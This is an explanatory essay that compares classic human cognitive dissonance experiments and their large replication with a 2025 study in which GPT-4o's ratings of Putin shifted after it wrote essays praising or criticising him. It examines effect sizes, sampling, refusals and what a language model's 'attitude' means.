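# Cognitive dissonance experiments on language models: induced compliance, free choice and attitude change after writing

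## The human experiments and the theories behind them

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, which pushes a person to change one of them. The American social psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues illustrate it in *Cognitive Dissonance* with Paul, who speaks up for animal welfare at the dinner table while eating a steak. Paul could reduce his discomfort by giving up steak or by deciding that ethically farmed meat does no real harm. Most research on dissonance concerns the second kind of response, in which people change an opinion to fit something they have already done.

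Psychologists have two main ways of producing this kind of attitude change in the laboratory. In induced compliance, the experimenter leads people to say or write something against their own view and then measures that view. In the free-choice experiment, people rate several things, choose between two of them, and then rate both again. Since 2025 researchers have tried these designs on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the best-known case, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, say that the model mimics humanlike cognitive dissonance. The strength of that comparison depends partly on what people do in the same experiments, and psychologists disagree about this more than they did a few years ago.

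### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith ran the classic induced compliance experiment at Stanford University and reported it in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Janis and King had shown a few years earlier that people who improvised a speech against their own view moved towards the position they argued for, and moved further than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. Kelman had then predicted that a larger reward for arguing against one's own view would change opinions more. He found the opposite, but more people had complied when the reward was larger, so his groups were no longer comparable.

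Festinger's theory gave a reason to expect Kelman's odd result. Take a man who believes X and has publicly said the opposite. Let D be the sum of the thoughts that clash with his having said it, chiefly his belief in X, and let C be the sum of the thoughts that fit with it, such as the money he got or the threat he faced. The amount of dissonance then depends on the fraction

D / (D + C).

If he gets more money, C grows and the fraction shrinks. When D and C are both 1, the fraction is a half, and when C rises to 9, it is a tenth. (These weights are only illustrative, since the theory gives no unit for measuring them.) The pressure to change his mind shrinks with the fraction, so his opinion should change most when he gets the smallest payment that will persuade him to make the statement.

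To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith needed an experience that everyone would mildly dislike. Each of 71 male students spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, then another half hour repeatedly giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn, while the experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes. The experimenter then said that the study was over and gave a false explanation of its purpose. He said it compared people who came to the tasks with no expectations to people who had first heard from a hired student that the tasks were enjoyable and exciting.

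The experiment ended there for the control group. With the other students, the experimenter became hesitant and embarrassed, and said that the hired student had just phoned to cancel and the next participant was already waiting. The experimenter asked them to stand in, now and perhaps again in future, and offered some of them one dollar and others twenty. Those who agreed went next door and told a young woman that the tasks were fun. She worked for the experimenters, and after the student said something positive, she replied that a friend had found the experiment boring. Most of the students assured her that it was really very interesting.

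Finally, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked him how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5, supposedly for a separate survey by the psychology department. The control group, which had told no lie, averaged −0.45, and the twenty-dollar group hardly differed at −0.05. The one-dollar group averaged +1.35, well above both the control group (p = .02) and the twenty-dollar group (p = .03).

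Two further checks make the result more persuasive. The interviewer also asked how much the students had learned about their own ability at the tasks, a question with no bearing on the lie, and the groups' answers barely differed. Festinger and Carlsmith also tested the explanation Janis and King would have given, that the one-dollar students had convinced themselves by arguing harder. Two raters scored transcripts of the secretly recorded conversations without knowing how much each student had been paid. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on all five scales.

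The evidence is thin by present standards. Each group had 20 students in the analysis, after Festinger and Carlsmith had dropped 11, all from the paid groups (seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group). Some had guessed the purpose, but three had refused the job and two had told the woman the truth. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, criticise this kind of exclusion in later studies, because people with the firmest views are the most likely to defy instructions and the least likely to change their minds. Excluding them makes the group look more persuadable than it was. With only 20 people in each group, a few such exclusions could affect the result.

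### From the lie to the essay

Later researchers mostly replaced the lie with counter-attitudinal writing, a short essay arguing against the view its writer held beforehand. A typical task has students argue for higher tuition fees. Researchers also began varying participants' freedom to refuse instead of their pay. They simply tell the "low-choice" group to write the essay, but remind the "high-choice" group that nobody has to do it when giving them the same instruction.

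In the study by Vaidis and colleagues, the instructions for the high-choice and low-choice groups differed only slightly. All the students who were to argue for a fee rise read that a university committee wanted arguments on both sides but already had enough against the rise, so they should write only in favour. The experimenter then told the low-choice group to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that participation was voluntary and "completely up to you", asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. This is a nominal choice, meaning that the instructions tell participants they may choose the task while steering them to one option. Very few people refuse to write, and only 28 did among the thousands of students whose ratings Vaidis and colleagues analysed.

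Like the small payment in 1959, the reminder leaves students without a ready reason for what they did. Students under orders can point to the order as their reason for writing the essay, just as the students paid twenty dollars could point to the money as their reason for lying. If the high-choice group then moves further towards the essay's position than the low-choice group, the difference is the choice effect.

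In Brehm's free-choice experiment of 1956, people rated a set of items, chose between two of them and rated them again. Harmon-Jones, Nail and Boniecki, in *Inconsistency in Cognition*, describe it as the first controlled test of dissonance theory. The spreading of alternatives (the rise in the chosen item's rating minus the rise in the rejected item's rating) is usually positive, though Johansson (2013) discusses a statistical artefact that can produce the same pattern. In Brehm's experiment, the act under study was the choice between two items, but "free choice" is also a common label for the high-choice group in an induced compliance experiment, whose members nearly all write the essay that the experimenter wanted.

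### Four theories of the shift

According to Festinger, discomfort drives the change. A student who opposes higher fees and has just argued for them holds two thoughts that clash, and softening the opposition eases the clash. In the original theory, choice matters only through C in the fraction. Having been ordered to write the essay is one more thought that fits with having written it, so it lowers the dissonance without removing it. Brehm and Cohen gave choice a larger role in 1962. As Buttlar and colleagues recount, researchers from then on treated choice as necessary for dissonance to change an attitude, and they assumed this stronger version in most later experiments.

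Daryl Bem's self-perception theory of 1965 explains attitude change without discomfort. Bem argued that people often have only a weak inner sense of what they think, and work it out as an onlooker would, from what they did and the circumstances. EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)* gives the example of someone who concludes that they like pistachio ice cream because they ate a lot of it without being urged to. Bem applied the idea to the Stanford experiment in 1967, and Wegner and Finstuen (1977) note that much of the later controversy grew from this reinterpretation. An onlooker would infer that a man who praised the tasks for a dollar probably liked them, whereas twenty dollars would explain the praise whether he liked them or not. In this theory, choice matters because a freely written essay is better evidence of the writer's opinion than one written to order.

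Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory keeps the idea that dissonance is uncomfortable, but attributes the discomfort to a clash between what people have done and their view of themselves as decent and sensible. On this account, the Stanford student is bothered less by having said the dull pegs were interesting than by having misled a stranger for a dollar when he thinks of himself as honest. His freedom to refuse matters because a lie he was forced to tell would reflect little on his character. The theory also implies that someone with a low opinion of himself would feel less discomfort.

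Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory starts from people's broader need to feel that they are, on the whole, good and capable. Acting against their views threatens that feeling, and the threat is greater when they chose the act freely, because it then reflects on them. Changing the view is one way to repair the feeling, but reflecting on an unrelated value that matters to them should also work, without any change of attitude. Steele and Liu reported in 1983 that affirming one's values did reduce the attitude change. Their samples were small even for the period, and one experiment had 24 people in four groups.

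All four theories predict a larger shift after a free choice than after an order, so even a very solid choice effect cannot distinguish between them. Measuring discomfort can help, since Bem's theory does not rely on it. So can reminding people of their original opinion, for which Greenwald (1975) sets out opposed predictions. On the dissonance view, keeping the initial attitude in mind sharpens the conflict and should produce more change. On Bem's view, people who know clearly what they think have less to infer from their behaviour and should change less. Janis and King favoured a different explanation, that people persuade themselves by producing arguments. It gives choice no obvious role, because people who write arguments for higher fees encounter those arguments whether or not they chose to write them.

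### The evidence on choice

Choice became central to the field partly because it seemed to resolve a contradiction between experiments on reward. Some, including Festinger and Carlsmith's, had found that small rewards changed opinions more than large ones. Others, including one by Rosenberg, had found that large rewards changed them more, as one would expect if people come to like what they are rewarded for. Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, suspected that Rosenberg's procedure had left people little freedom to decline. In their first experiment, small rewards changed attitudes more when people felt free to refuse, and large rewards did when they had less freedom. In a second, they followed Rosenberg's procedure closely and got his result, then altered it so that people could still back out once they knew what they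 would be paid, and got the opposite result.

The two experiments are elegant but had very few participants. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists 55 for the first and 50 for the second, each spread over five groups. Later work suggested that the effect required further conditions. In *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, an experiment in which 108 women told someone that a dull task was interesting, small rewards changed attitudes more than large ones only when the women had a choice and the lie did some harm. Experiments from 1996 then found attitude change without any bad consequences, again with about ten people per group. After that, the harm requirement lost support, but the choice requirement remained.

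Vaidis and colleagues ran a much larger study, modelled on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper. The 1983 experiment had 30 participants and found a difference between groups of d = 2.40, where d is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. This is far larger than the typical effect in social psychology, which is between 0.3 and 0.45. For the new study, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. The researchers fixed the design and main analyses before collecting any data, and chose a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.20 to 0.25. After exclusions, 3,822 students remained for the main comparison.

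In most laboratories the topic was a rise in tuition fees. The students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. Besides the high-choice and low-choice groups, a third group wrote, under high choice, about other policies that a future committee might look into. This group matters because the low-choice group is a poor baseline on its own: its members have also argued against their own view and may feel some dissonance too. Most students had rated the policy in a survey at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure change directly. The averages, all on nine-point scales, were these:

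| | For the fee rise, free to refuse | For the fee rise, told to write | Other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise before | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the rise after | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

Students who were told they could refuse felt much freer, but this made no difference to their opinion of the fee rise. The effect of choice on ratings after the essay was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), which rules out even the small effect that the researchers had planned for. Excluding students who ignored the essay instructions, as older studies did, did not substantially change the result. The laboratories' results did not differ significantly, which counts against the idea that a few of them ran the procedure badly.

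Students who had argued for the fee rise under high choice supported it modestly more afterwards than those who had written about other policies (d = 0.26). Their ratings rose by about one point, but ratings also rose by about half a point in the group that never argued for higher fees, so the essay accounts for only about half of the change. Students who had argued for the rise still firmly opposed it, with an average rating of 2.6 out of 9.

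The cause of that half-point shift is less clear. Students who argued for the rise reported more discomfort, and much more inner conflict, than those who wrote about other policies, and Vaidis and colleagues count this against Bem's theory. But within the high-choice group, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the rise, and the statistical analysis did not support the idea that discomfort had caused the change. Perhaps the students who most disliked the proposal were also the most uncomfortable arguing for it. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out that the writers had simply persuaded themselves, which would explain why the shift was the same size with and without choice.

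### Felt freedom

Defenders of the classic view have two main replies. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice students rated their felt choice near the middle of the scale (4.44 in the table). Perhaps these students also felt free enough to experience dissonance, which would mean there was no true low-choice group. Sleegers and colleagues, who include several leaders of the replication, compared the rating with those from 61 earlier studies that had measured felt choice. It was on the high side, but nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups, and the researchers had interpreted those results as support for the theory.

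In the other reply, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the replication data using how free each student said they had felt instead of which instruction they had received. Students who had argued for the fee rise moved towards it only if they reported high freedom. Pauer, Linne and Erb also suggested that telling students they are free to refuse may no longer separate one group from another, because consent forms now stress that taking part is voluntary and people routinely "choose" to accept browser cookies.

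The reanalysis is consistent with the classic idea but does not reproduce the classic result. Students were not assigned to feel free, so something else may explain both the feeling and the attitude change. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that strong opposition to higher fees could make students feel less free and also make them harder to persuade, which would produce the pattern without dissonance. They add that among students who wrote about other policies, more felt freedom went with less change, which dissonance theory does not explain. Pauer, Linne and Erb also acknowledge that they did not register their analysis in advance. An experiment with adequately sized groups and a much larger difference in felt freedom than that between 4.44 and 6.50 would be a better test than analysing the same data again.

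Lehr and colleagues report that GPT-4o changed its ratings more after ostensibly choosing which essay to write than after being assigned one, and they present this as part of what makes its behaviour humanlike. The result matches the classic experiments, most of which had between ten and thirty participants per group, but not the replication with 3,822 students, where attitudes shifted just as much under instruction. The reanalysis does not resolve this mismatch, because it concerns how free people felt, whereas the extra shift in GPT-4o followed a difference in what the model was told. A model could show a reliable choice effect and still not be following the human pattern, because it is no longer clear that people have such an effect. There is much firmer evidence that people's attitudes shift after writing the essay, whether or not they chose it.

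### Context windows, turns and sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its context window is all the text it can take into account when it produces the next token, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies.

A conversation turn is a single message from the user or the model. When a user sends a new message, the chat software normally resends the earlier turns to the model with it. So if a researcher asks for an essay in one turn and a rating in the next, the whole essay is in the context window when the model produces the rating. In a new conversation, the essay is absent unless the software carries over notes from earlier chats.

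A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, usually with some randomness. The same question can therefore get a rating of 4 on one run and 5 on the next. Researchers run each version of an experiment many times and compare the averages, as they would with groups of people, but the variation comes from repeated samples of a single model rather than from differences between individuals.

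## How an induced compliance experiment is run on a chatbot

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on GPT-4o. Study 1 tests whether writing an essay about Putin changes the model's later ratings of him. Study 2 also compares giving the model a nominal choice of essay with ordering it to write a particular one. Two researchers ran Study 1 between 14 and 20 October 2024, entering prompts by hand on the ChatGPT website from three paid accounts. They turned off ChatGPT's memory feature so that nothing would carry over between conversations.

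### From the essay request to the ratings

Each conversation began with a request for an essay of about 600 words. The researchers said they were preparing materials for a future study, whose participants would read an essay presenting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" which kind to write, but that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. They asked for pro-Putin essays in 50 conversations and anti-Putin essays in another 50. Experiments with human participants use the same kind of nominal choice. Every conversation in Study 1 included it, so the study cannot show whether it makes any difference.

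In the remaining 50 conversations, the control group, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution (the bell curve). Again the researchers told it that it could choose which type of essay to write. They needed this group because they never asked GPT-4o to rate Putin before it wrote. The "attitude change" in Study 1 is therefore a difference between groups of conversations, as in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, and not a change within any one conversation. Having essays on both sides also helps, because if just mentioning Putin raised or lowered the ratings, both essay groups would have moved away from the control group in the same direction.

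After GPT-4o finished the essay, the researchers thanked it and said they were moving on to "an unrelated task". They asked it to judge Putin from its broad knowledge of him and the world, to give its "true perceptions", and not to base its answers on the earlier task. Lehr and colleagues were worried about demand characteristics, which are hints in a procedure about the answer the researcher wants. A request for a positive essay might suggest that the user likes Putin, and the model's answers might then shift to match that opinion. They had noticed that GPT-4o rated Putin higher after a user simply called him underrated.

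Lehr and colleagues argue that a shift is more impressive if it persists despite this instruction to disregard the essay. That is reasonable up to a point, but the essay remains in the context window, and a model may follow the instruction only partly.

GPT-4o then answered four questions about Putin on scales from 1 to 7: how good a leader he is overall, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. Every point had a label. For overall leadership, 1 meant "very bad", 4 "neither good nor bad" and 7 "very good". The model could answer between two whole numbers.

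In a human questionnaire, the answer to one question can affect the answer to the next. The researchers avoided this with a feature of the ChatGPT website that lets a user edit an earlier message and rerun the conversation from there. They asked one question, recorded the answer, and then replaced the question with another. This removed the old question and its answer from the context window but kept the essay. Each essay therefore led to four ratings, or 600 across the 150 conversations. Human participants can't be made to forget a question, so the chatbot experiment isolates each answer better than a human one.

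### Matched sets and double scoring

During pilot work, the researchers noticed that ChatGPT generally rated Putin lower on one account than on the other two. The difference seemed to last a few days and then change. They called these patterns "personalities" and guessed that OpenAI was giving different accounts different versions of the model or different standing instructions.

This could have produced a false result. If the researchers had run all the anti-Putin conversations on the account with the low ratings, the anti-Putin average would have been low even if the essays had no effect. They therefore ran the conversations in sets of three (one pro-Putin, one control and one anti-Putin), with each set on one account in a single day. Any quirk of the account then affected all three groups about equally.

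The matching keeps the comparison between groups fair, but it can't be used to work out how many versions of GPT-4o took part. The main tests treat the matched conversations as unrelated, so differences between accounts remain in the measured spread. If anything, this makes the effects look slightly smaller than they would if conversations were compared within each set.

GPT-4o usually gave a number along with a few sentences of comment, and occasionally the two did not match. It might describe Putin as between "slightly bad" and "somewhat bad", which corresponds to 2.5 on the scale, and then give a rating of 3.5. Lehr and colleagues had not foreseen this, so they decided afterwards to record both a numeric and a verbal score for every answer, and used the average of the two in the main analysis. Two people coded the answers independently. They let the verbal score differ from the number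 only when the model had used the scale's own labels and those labels plainly contradicted the number. A vaguer comment, such as that Putin "leans" towards being somewhat bad, did not count.

Researchers who make up a scoring rule after seeing the data can, even unintentionally, pick one that favours their hypothesis. In this experiment, the choice of rule barely changes the result. The difference between the pro-Putin and control groups is d = 2.21 using the numbers alone, 2.11 using the words alone and 2.16 using the average.

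Lehr and colleagues describe both studies as preregistered, meaning that they publicly recorded their plans in advance. For Study 1, they registered the plan after collecting the conversations, but report that they had not yet examined the data. This is a weaker safeguard than registering before collecting the data. But ratings had moved towards the essay in all 12 of their pilots, so the basic result is unlikely to depend on how they analysed this one dataset.

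### The size of the shift in scale points

The averages on the original seven-point scales were these:

| Question | After a pro-Putin essay | After the control essay | After an anti-Putin essay | Gap between pro and anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 4.71 | 3.91 | 3.17 | 1.5 |
| Positive or negative for Russia | 4.57 | 3.03 | 2.44 | 2.1 |
| Economic effectiveness | 5.23 | 4.67 | 4.07 | 1.2 |
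| Visionary or short-sighted | 5.16 | 5.05 | 4.44 | 0.7 |

GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership close to "slightly bad" on average after writing an anti-Putin essay, and a little short of "slightly good" after writing a pro-Putin one. The gap of a point and a half on a seven-point scale is substantial, especially after an instruction to ignore the essay, though neither average was extreme.

The pro-Putin essays raised the rating of Putin's effect on Russia by about a point and a half but made no clear difference to the rating of his vision (p = .17). The vision rating was already just above 5 in the control group, and no group averaged much more than 5 on any question. Perhaps GPT-4o rarely gives Putin more than mild approval, whatever it has just written.

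For their main result, Lehr and colleagues combined the four questions into one score. They standardised each question by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then combined the four and standardised the result again. The combined score averaged 1.04 after pro-Putin essays, 0.00 after control essays and −1.03 after anti-Putin essays. A difference of 1 is one standard deviation of the combined score across the conversations, not one point on the seven-point scale.

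On this combined score, the pro-Putin group differed from the control group by d = 2.16, the anti-Putin group differed from it by d = 1.80, and the two Putin groups differed from each other by d = 3.78 (p < .0001 for all three).

### Why the effect sizes are so large

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages. When the groups are the same size, s is the square root of the average of their two squared standard deviations:

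s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Take the leadership question. After pro-Putin essays the average was 4.710, with a standard deviation of 0.453. After control essays the average was 3.905, with a standard deviation of 0.425. So:

- the difference is 4.710 − 3.905 = 0.805 points;
- the spread is √((0.453² + 0.425²) / 2) = 0.439 points;
- d is 0.805 / 0.439 = 1.83.

A shift of 0.8 points produces such a large d because the ratings within each group barely vary. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same shift would have given d = 0.54.

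In a human experiment, most of the spread in answers comes from people disagreeing with each other. In the tuition-fee experiment by Vaidis and colleagues, students who wrote in favour of the rise were 0.46 points more supportive of it on a nine-point scale than students who wrote about other policies (d = 0.26), which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. In Study 1, the spread comes instead from repeated samples of one model. The human equivalent would be to ask one student the same question 50 times, wiping the student's memory in between, and divide by the standard deviation of those answers, which would probably also give a very large d.

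In some pilots, d was extremely large or could not be calculated. In one, all 15 conversations that followed a freely chosen positive essay about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, produced a rating of 5, and all ten matching control conversations produced a 4. The groups differed by one point, but both had a standard deviation of zero, so d was undefined. In another pilot, ratings of Putin's effect on Russia were 2.9 points apart after freely chosen positive and negative essays. That difference was not vastly larger than in Study 1, but d came to 18.8 because the ratings within each group varied so little.

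Other research on chatbots has also found very large values. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives d = 6.31 for GPT's preference for itself in prompts that included its true name. But repeated sampling does not guarantee a large d. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reran a set of well-known psychology experiments on GPT-3.5. One of them, on how descriptions of order and randomness affect people's motivation, gave d = 0.06, compared with 0.49 in the original human study and −0.02 in a large human replication. Six other experiments could not be analysed because the model gave virtually the same answer every time, which the paper calls the "correct answer" effect.

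A technical setting is another reason for caution about d. Developers who call a model from their own programs, through an API, can often reduce the randomness with which it picks each token. This would normally make the answers more uniform, so d could rise a great deal even if the essay moved the average rating no further.

Lehr and colleagues compare their effect sizes with human ones and conclude that GPT-4o's are larger. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, Lehr calls the effects statistically "enormous" and adds that people's ratings of a public figure do not typically move so far after only 600 words. The calculations are correct, but comparing the d values is not informative, because d divides the shift by the spread of ratings, which reflects disagreement among people in the human studies and the inconsistency of a single system in the GPT-4o study.

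Lehr's remark about how far the ratings moved is better supported, because scale points do not depend on the spread of the ratings. The 0.8-point rise on the leadership question is about 13% of its scale's range, while the half-point effect in the tuition-fee experiment is about 6%. The comparison is still rough, because the students wrote three short paragraphs about a policy that most of them strongly opposed, while GPT-4o wrote 600 words about a politician it rated near the middle of the scale. Study 1 had no human group that wrote the same essays and answered the same questions, so we can't tell from it whether people's ratings would have moved less.

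### What 150 conversations can establish

The number of conversations affects the significance test in a simple way. When two groups each contain n conversations, the test statistic is

t = d × √(n / 2).

With 50 conversations per group, t is five times d. Lehr and colleagues' t of 10.82 for the pro-Putin and control groups is five times the d of 2.164. With 100 conversations per group and the same d, t would be about 15.3 and the p-value would be smaller, but the researchers would still have tested only GPT-4o.

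In a human experiment, every additional participant is another person with their own history and opinions, so a well-chosen sample of 150 people can support a conclusion about other people like them. An additional conversation with GPT-4o gives a more precise estimate of how the same system responds to the same prompts. Study 1 provides very convincing evidence on this narrower question. If someone had run another 50 conversations per group on the same accounts that week, the ratings would almost certainly have moved in the same direction.

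For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is one, or perhaps a few if OpenAI was serving several versions. Study 1 also used only one politician and one wording of each request, so 150 conversations cannot show whether a different politician or wording would give the same result. Lehr and colleagues partly checked this in their pilots, where essays about Xi Jinping and Sisi also shifted the ratings. To generalise across models, researchers would need to run the experiment on many of them and treat each model as a single case, however many conversations they held with it.

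Some researchers use separate labels for human participants and model outputs, which makes the difference between them clear. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which reruns political psychology experiments on several models, lists the number of people in the original study next to the number of "generations", or model outputs. One condition had 194 people in the original and 48 generations in the rerun.

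### What the chatbot version leaves out

Lehr and colleagues did not have to recruit anyone, which removes the usual worries about who volunteers and who drops out. However, Festinger and Carlsmith excluded students who had guessed the purpose of their experiment, and there is no obvious way to do this with GPT-4o. Many textbooks and web pages describe induced compliance experiments, and the model's training data very probably contained some of these descriptions. Study 1 does not test whether the model's answers draw on them.

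Human experiments also depend on a cover story. Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment would have lost much of its value if the students had connected the final interview with the lie. In Study 1, the ratings followed the essay in the same conversation, and the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore the essay. That instruction would probably have revealed the experiment's purpose to human participants. The researchers did not test whether GPT-4o accepted their explanation, and it is unclear how they could have.

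The essay also had no consequences for GPT-4o. A student who argues for higher tuition fees may end up paying them, and the students at Stanford had just misled a stranger. GPT-4o could not lose money or embarrass itself in front of someone it would meet again, and with the memory feature off, no later conversation would refer back to the essay. The researchers collected only the ratings of Putin and the comments that came with them, and did not try to measure anything like discomfort.

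When GPT-4o refused to write the essay or complete another part of the task, the researchers discarded the conversation and ran it again. This could produce the bias that Vaidis and colleagues criticised in human studies, if the model would have rated Putin lowest in the conversations where it refused to praise him.

This bias is probably small, since Lehr and colleagues say that refusals on the website were rare. Suppose three of the 50 pro-Putin conversations replaced refusals, and each discarded conversation would have produced a leadership rating two points lower than its replacement did. Using the discarded conversations instead would have lowered the group's average by 0.12 points, while the gap between the pro-Putin and control groups was 0.8 points.

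Refusals were a far bigger problem in a pilot that used the API. ChatGPT's model refused to answer at least one question about Putin in 12 of 20 control conversations with the free-choice wording, and in all 20 control conversations with an order to write the essay. This is the main reason the two published studies used the website. Lehr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's standing instructions on the website make the model more willing to help, but they could not confirm this. The studies therefore tested ChatGPT as a product, including instructions the researchers could not see, rather than GPT-4o on its own.

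### Repetitions on other models

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated Study 1 three times with the original prompts, once through the chat website and twice through the API. They also varied whether the model or the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay each time. They compared only pro-Putin with anti-Putin essays, so they did not need the control conversations, where most of the refusals in Lehr and colleagues' study had occurred. Their results make it unlikely that the basic shift depends on how one team used the chat website.

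Both teams tested GPT-4o, however, and as of early December 2026 no one appears to have published a repetition of Study 1 on a model released in 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because companies change how they train their models and what standing instructions they give them. After their first two pilots, Lehr and colleagues suspected that an unannounced update to GPT-4o had weakened one of the effects they were studying.

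The closest evidence on newer models comes from experiments with a different design. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines how models' stated beliefs change as they read more text or face attempts to persuade them. The rate of change in GPT-5's stated beliefs reached 72.7% when the persuasion relied on relevant facts and 65.7% when it relied on empathy. Text in the context window can evidently still change a newer model's answers a lot. But the model in these persuasion tests reads someone else's arguments, while induced compliance requires it to write the arguments itself.

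In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) also use the term cognitive dissonance in a study of several commercial and open models. They report that the models contradicted themselves and then rationalised at length, a different outcome from a shift in ratings after an essay. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) includes Festinger and Carlsmith's boring-task experiment, but uses language models to simulate human participants who follow particular psychological theories.

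Repeating Study 1 directly would be fairly easy. Researchers could give its prompts to a range of current models, count refusals, and report each model's shift in scale points. The spread of those shifts would show how much models differ, which more conversations with GPT-4o alone cannot show.

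## What counts as a model's attitude, and as writing against it

Study 1 averages ratings that a model gave with an essay in its context window, and running it on more models would produce more averages of the same kind. Lehr and colleagues call a difference between such averages "attitude change". When psychologists use that phrase about a person, they usually mean a fairly lasting change that would also show in the person's answers to other questions and in their behavior. For a language model, "attitude" could refer to at least four things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

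### Four meanings of attitude

In the narrowest sense, a model's attitude is a single answer. If GPT-4o rates Putin's leadership at 4, its attitude in that conversation is 4. It may answer 5 in the next conversation, so one answer is weak evidence even of how the model usually answers.

The distribution of answers over many fresh conversations is more informative. Geng and colleagues, in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a model's stated belief this way. They write p(y | x, c) for the probability of answer y to question x when the text c is already in the context window. A belief shift is then a move from

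p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c),

where ∅ is an empty context. A useful name for what this measures is expressed attitude: the rating or verdict a model gives when asked, with no claim about what lies behind it. Study 1 measured expressed attitudes. Its control group was not quite the empty case, since those conversations contained an essay on the bell curve, but that essay had nothing to do with Putin.

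If a model's attitude is a disposition, its answers should stay similar when the question is reworded. Someone who thinks Putin is a mediocre leader should give similar answers about his leadership and his leadership style. In the control groups of Lehr and colleagues' first pilot, GPT-4o's average for overall leadership was 3.97 after the free-choice wording and 3.98 after an order. In their third pilot, the corresponding averages for leadership style were 2.52 and 2.94. Part of the difference between the pilots may come from a model update that the researchers suspected had occurred between them.

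The rating of Putin's vision was no steadier, averaging about 5.85 in the control groups of the second pilot and 5.05 in the control group of Study 1. Between the two, the researchers changed the procedure slightly, for example by telling the model to disregard the earlier task. The drop of 0.8 points is as large as the rise in leadership ratings after a pro-Putin essay in Study 1. If small changes in procedure can move a rating that far, the rating is weak evidence of a stable disposition.

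Attitude could also mean something inside the network. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for this in Gemma 3, a Google model whose weights are public. They gave the model yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and completed each one with both "Yes" and "No". As the model processed that final word, they recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes internally. They then fitted a classifier that separates true from false answers along one direction in those numbers. For any new set of questions they could calculate a margin,

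margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the classifier's score, a⁺ is the true answer to question q and a⁻ is the false one. A positive margin means that true answers still fall on the "factual" side. A negative margin means that the two sides have swapped.

The researchers then placed scripted conversations in the context window. In one, the model talks about its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for questions on the topic of the conversation turned negative, while the margin for general science questions held roughly steady. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

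In a third script, two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role play rather than a change in what the model "believes". So even an internal change that follows the text may not be an attitude in the human sense.

In this work, the margin moved much less when the script had a user request a science-fiction story and the model supply it than it did in the conversations. This bears on the Putin essays because GPT-4o also wrote them openly on request, as material for somebody else's study. Its ratings might therefore have moved with little change in its internal representation of Putin. The comparison is loose, since an essay about a real politician is not fiction. Outsiders can't check GPT-4o's internal representation because OpenAI has not released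 the weights, but they could run the same test on an open model.

### Whether either essay opposed a prior view

The students in the tuition-fee experiment were clearly writing against their own view, since most of them strongly opposed the rise. Lehr and colleagues also call their essays counter-attitudinal, but they expected a model trained on both sides of an issue to be "relatively centrist". GPT-4o's ratings of overall leadership were centrist, averaging just under the midpoint of 4. They also clustered tightly, so the average does not come from a mixture of very high and very low ratings.

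A rating at the midpoint of a scale has no opposite side, which is a problem for the 0-to-100 agreement scale that Geng and colleagues use. They count a shift as positive if it goes against the initial stance, which means upwards from below 50 and downwards from above 50. Their formula gives no direction for a model that starts at exactly 50. GPT-4o's leadership ratings rose after praise of Putin and fell after criticism, but neither change reversed a prior lean because the model hardly had one.

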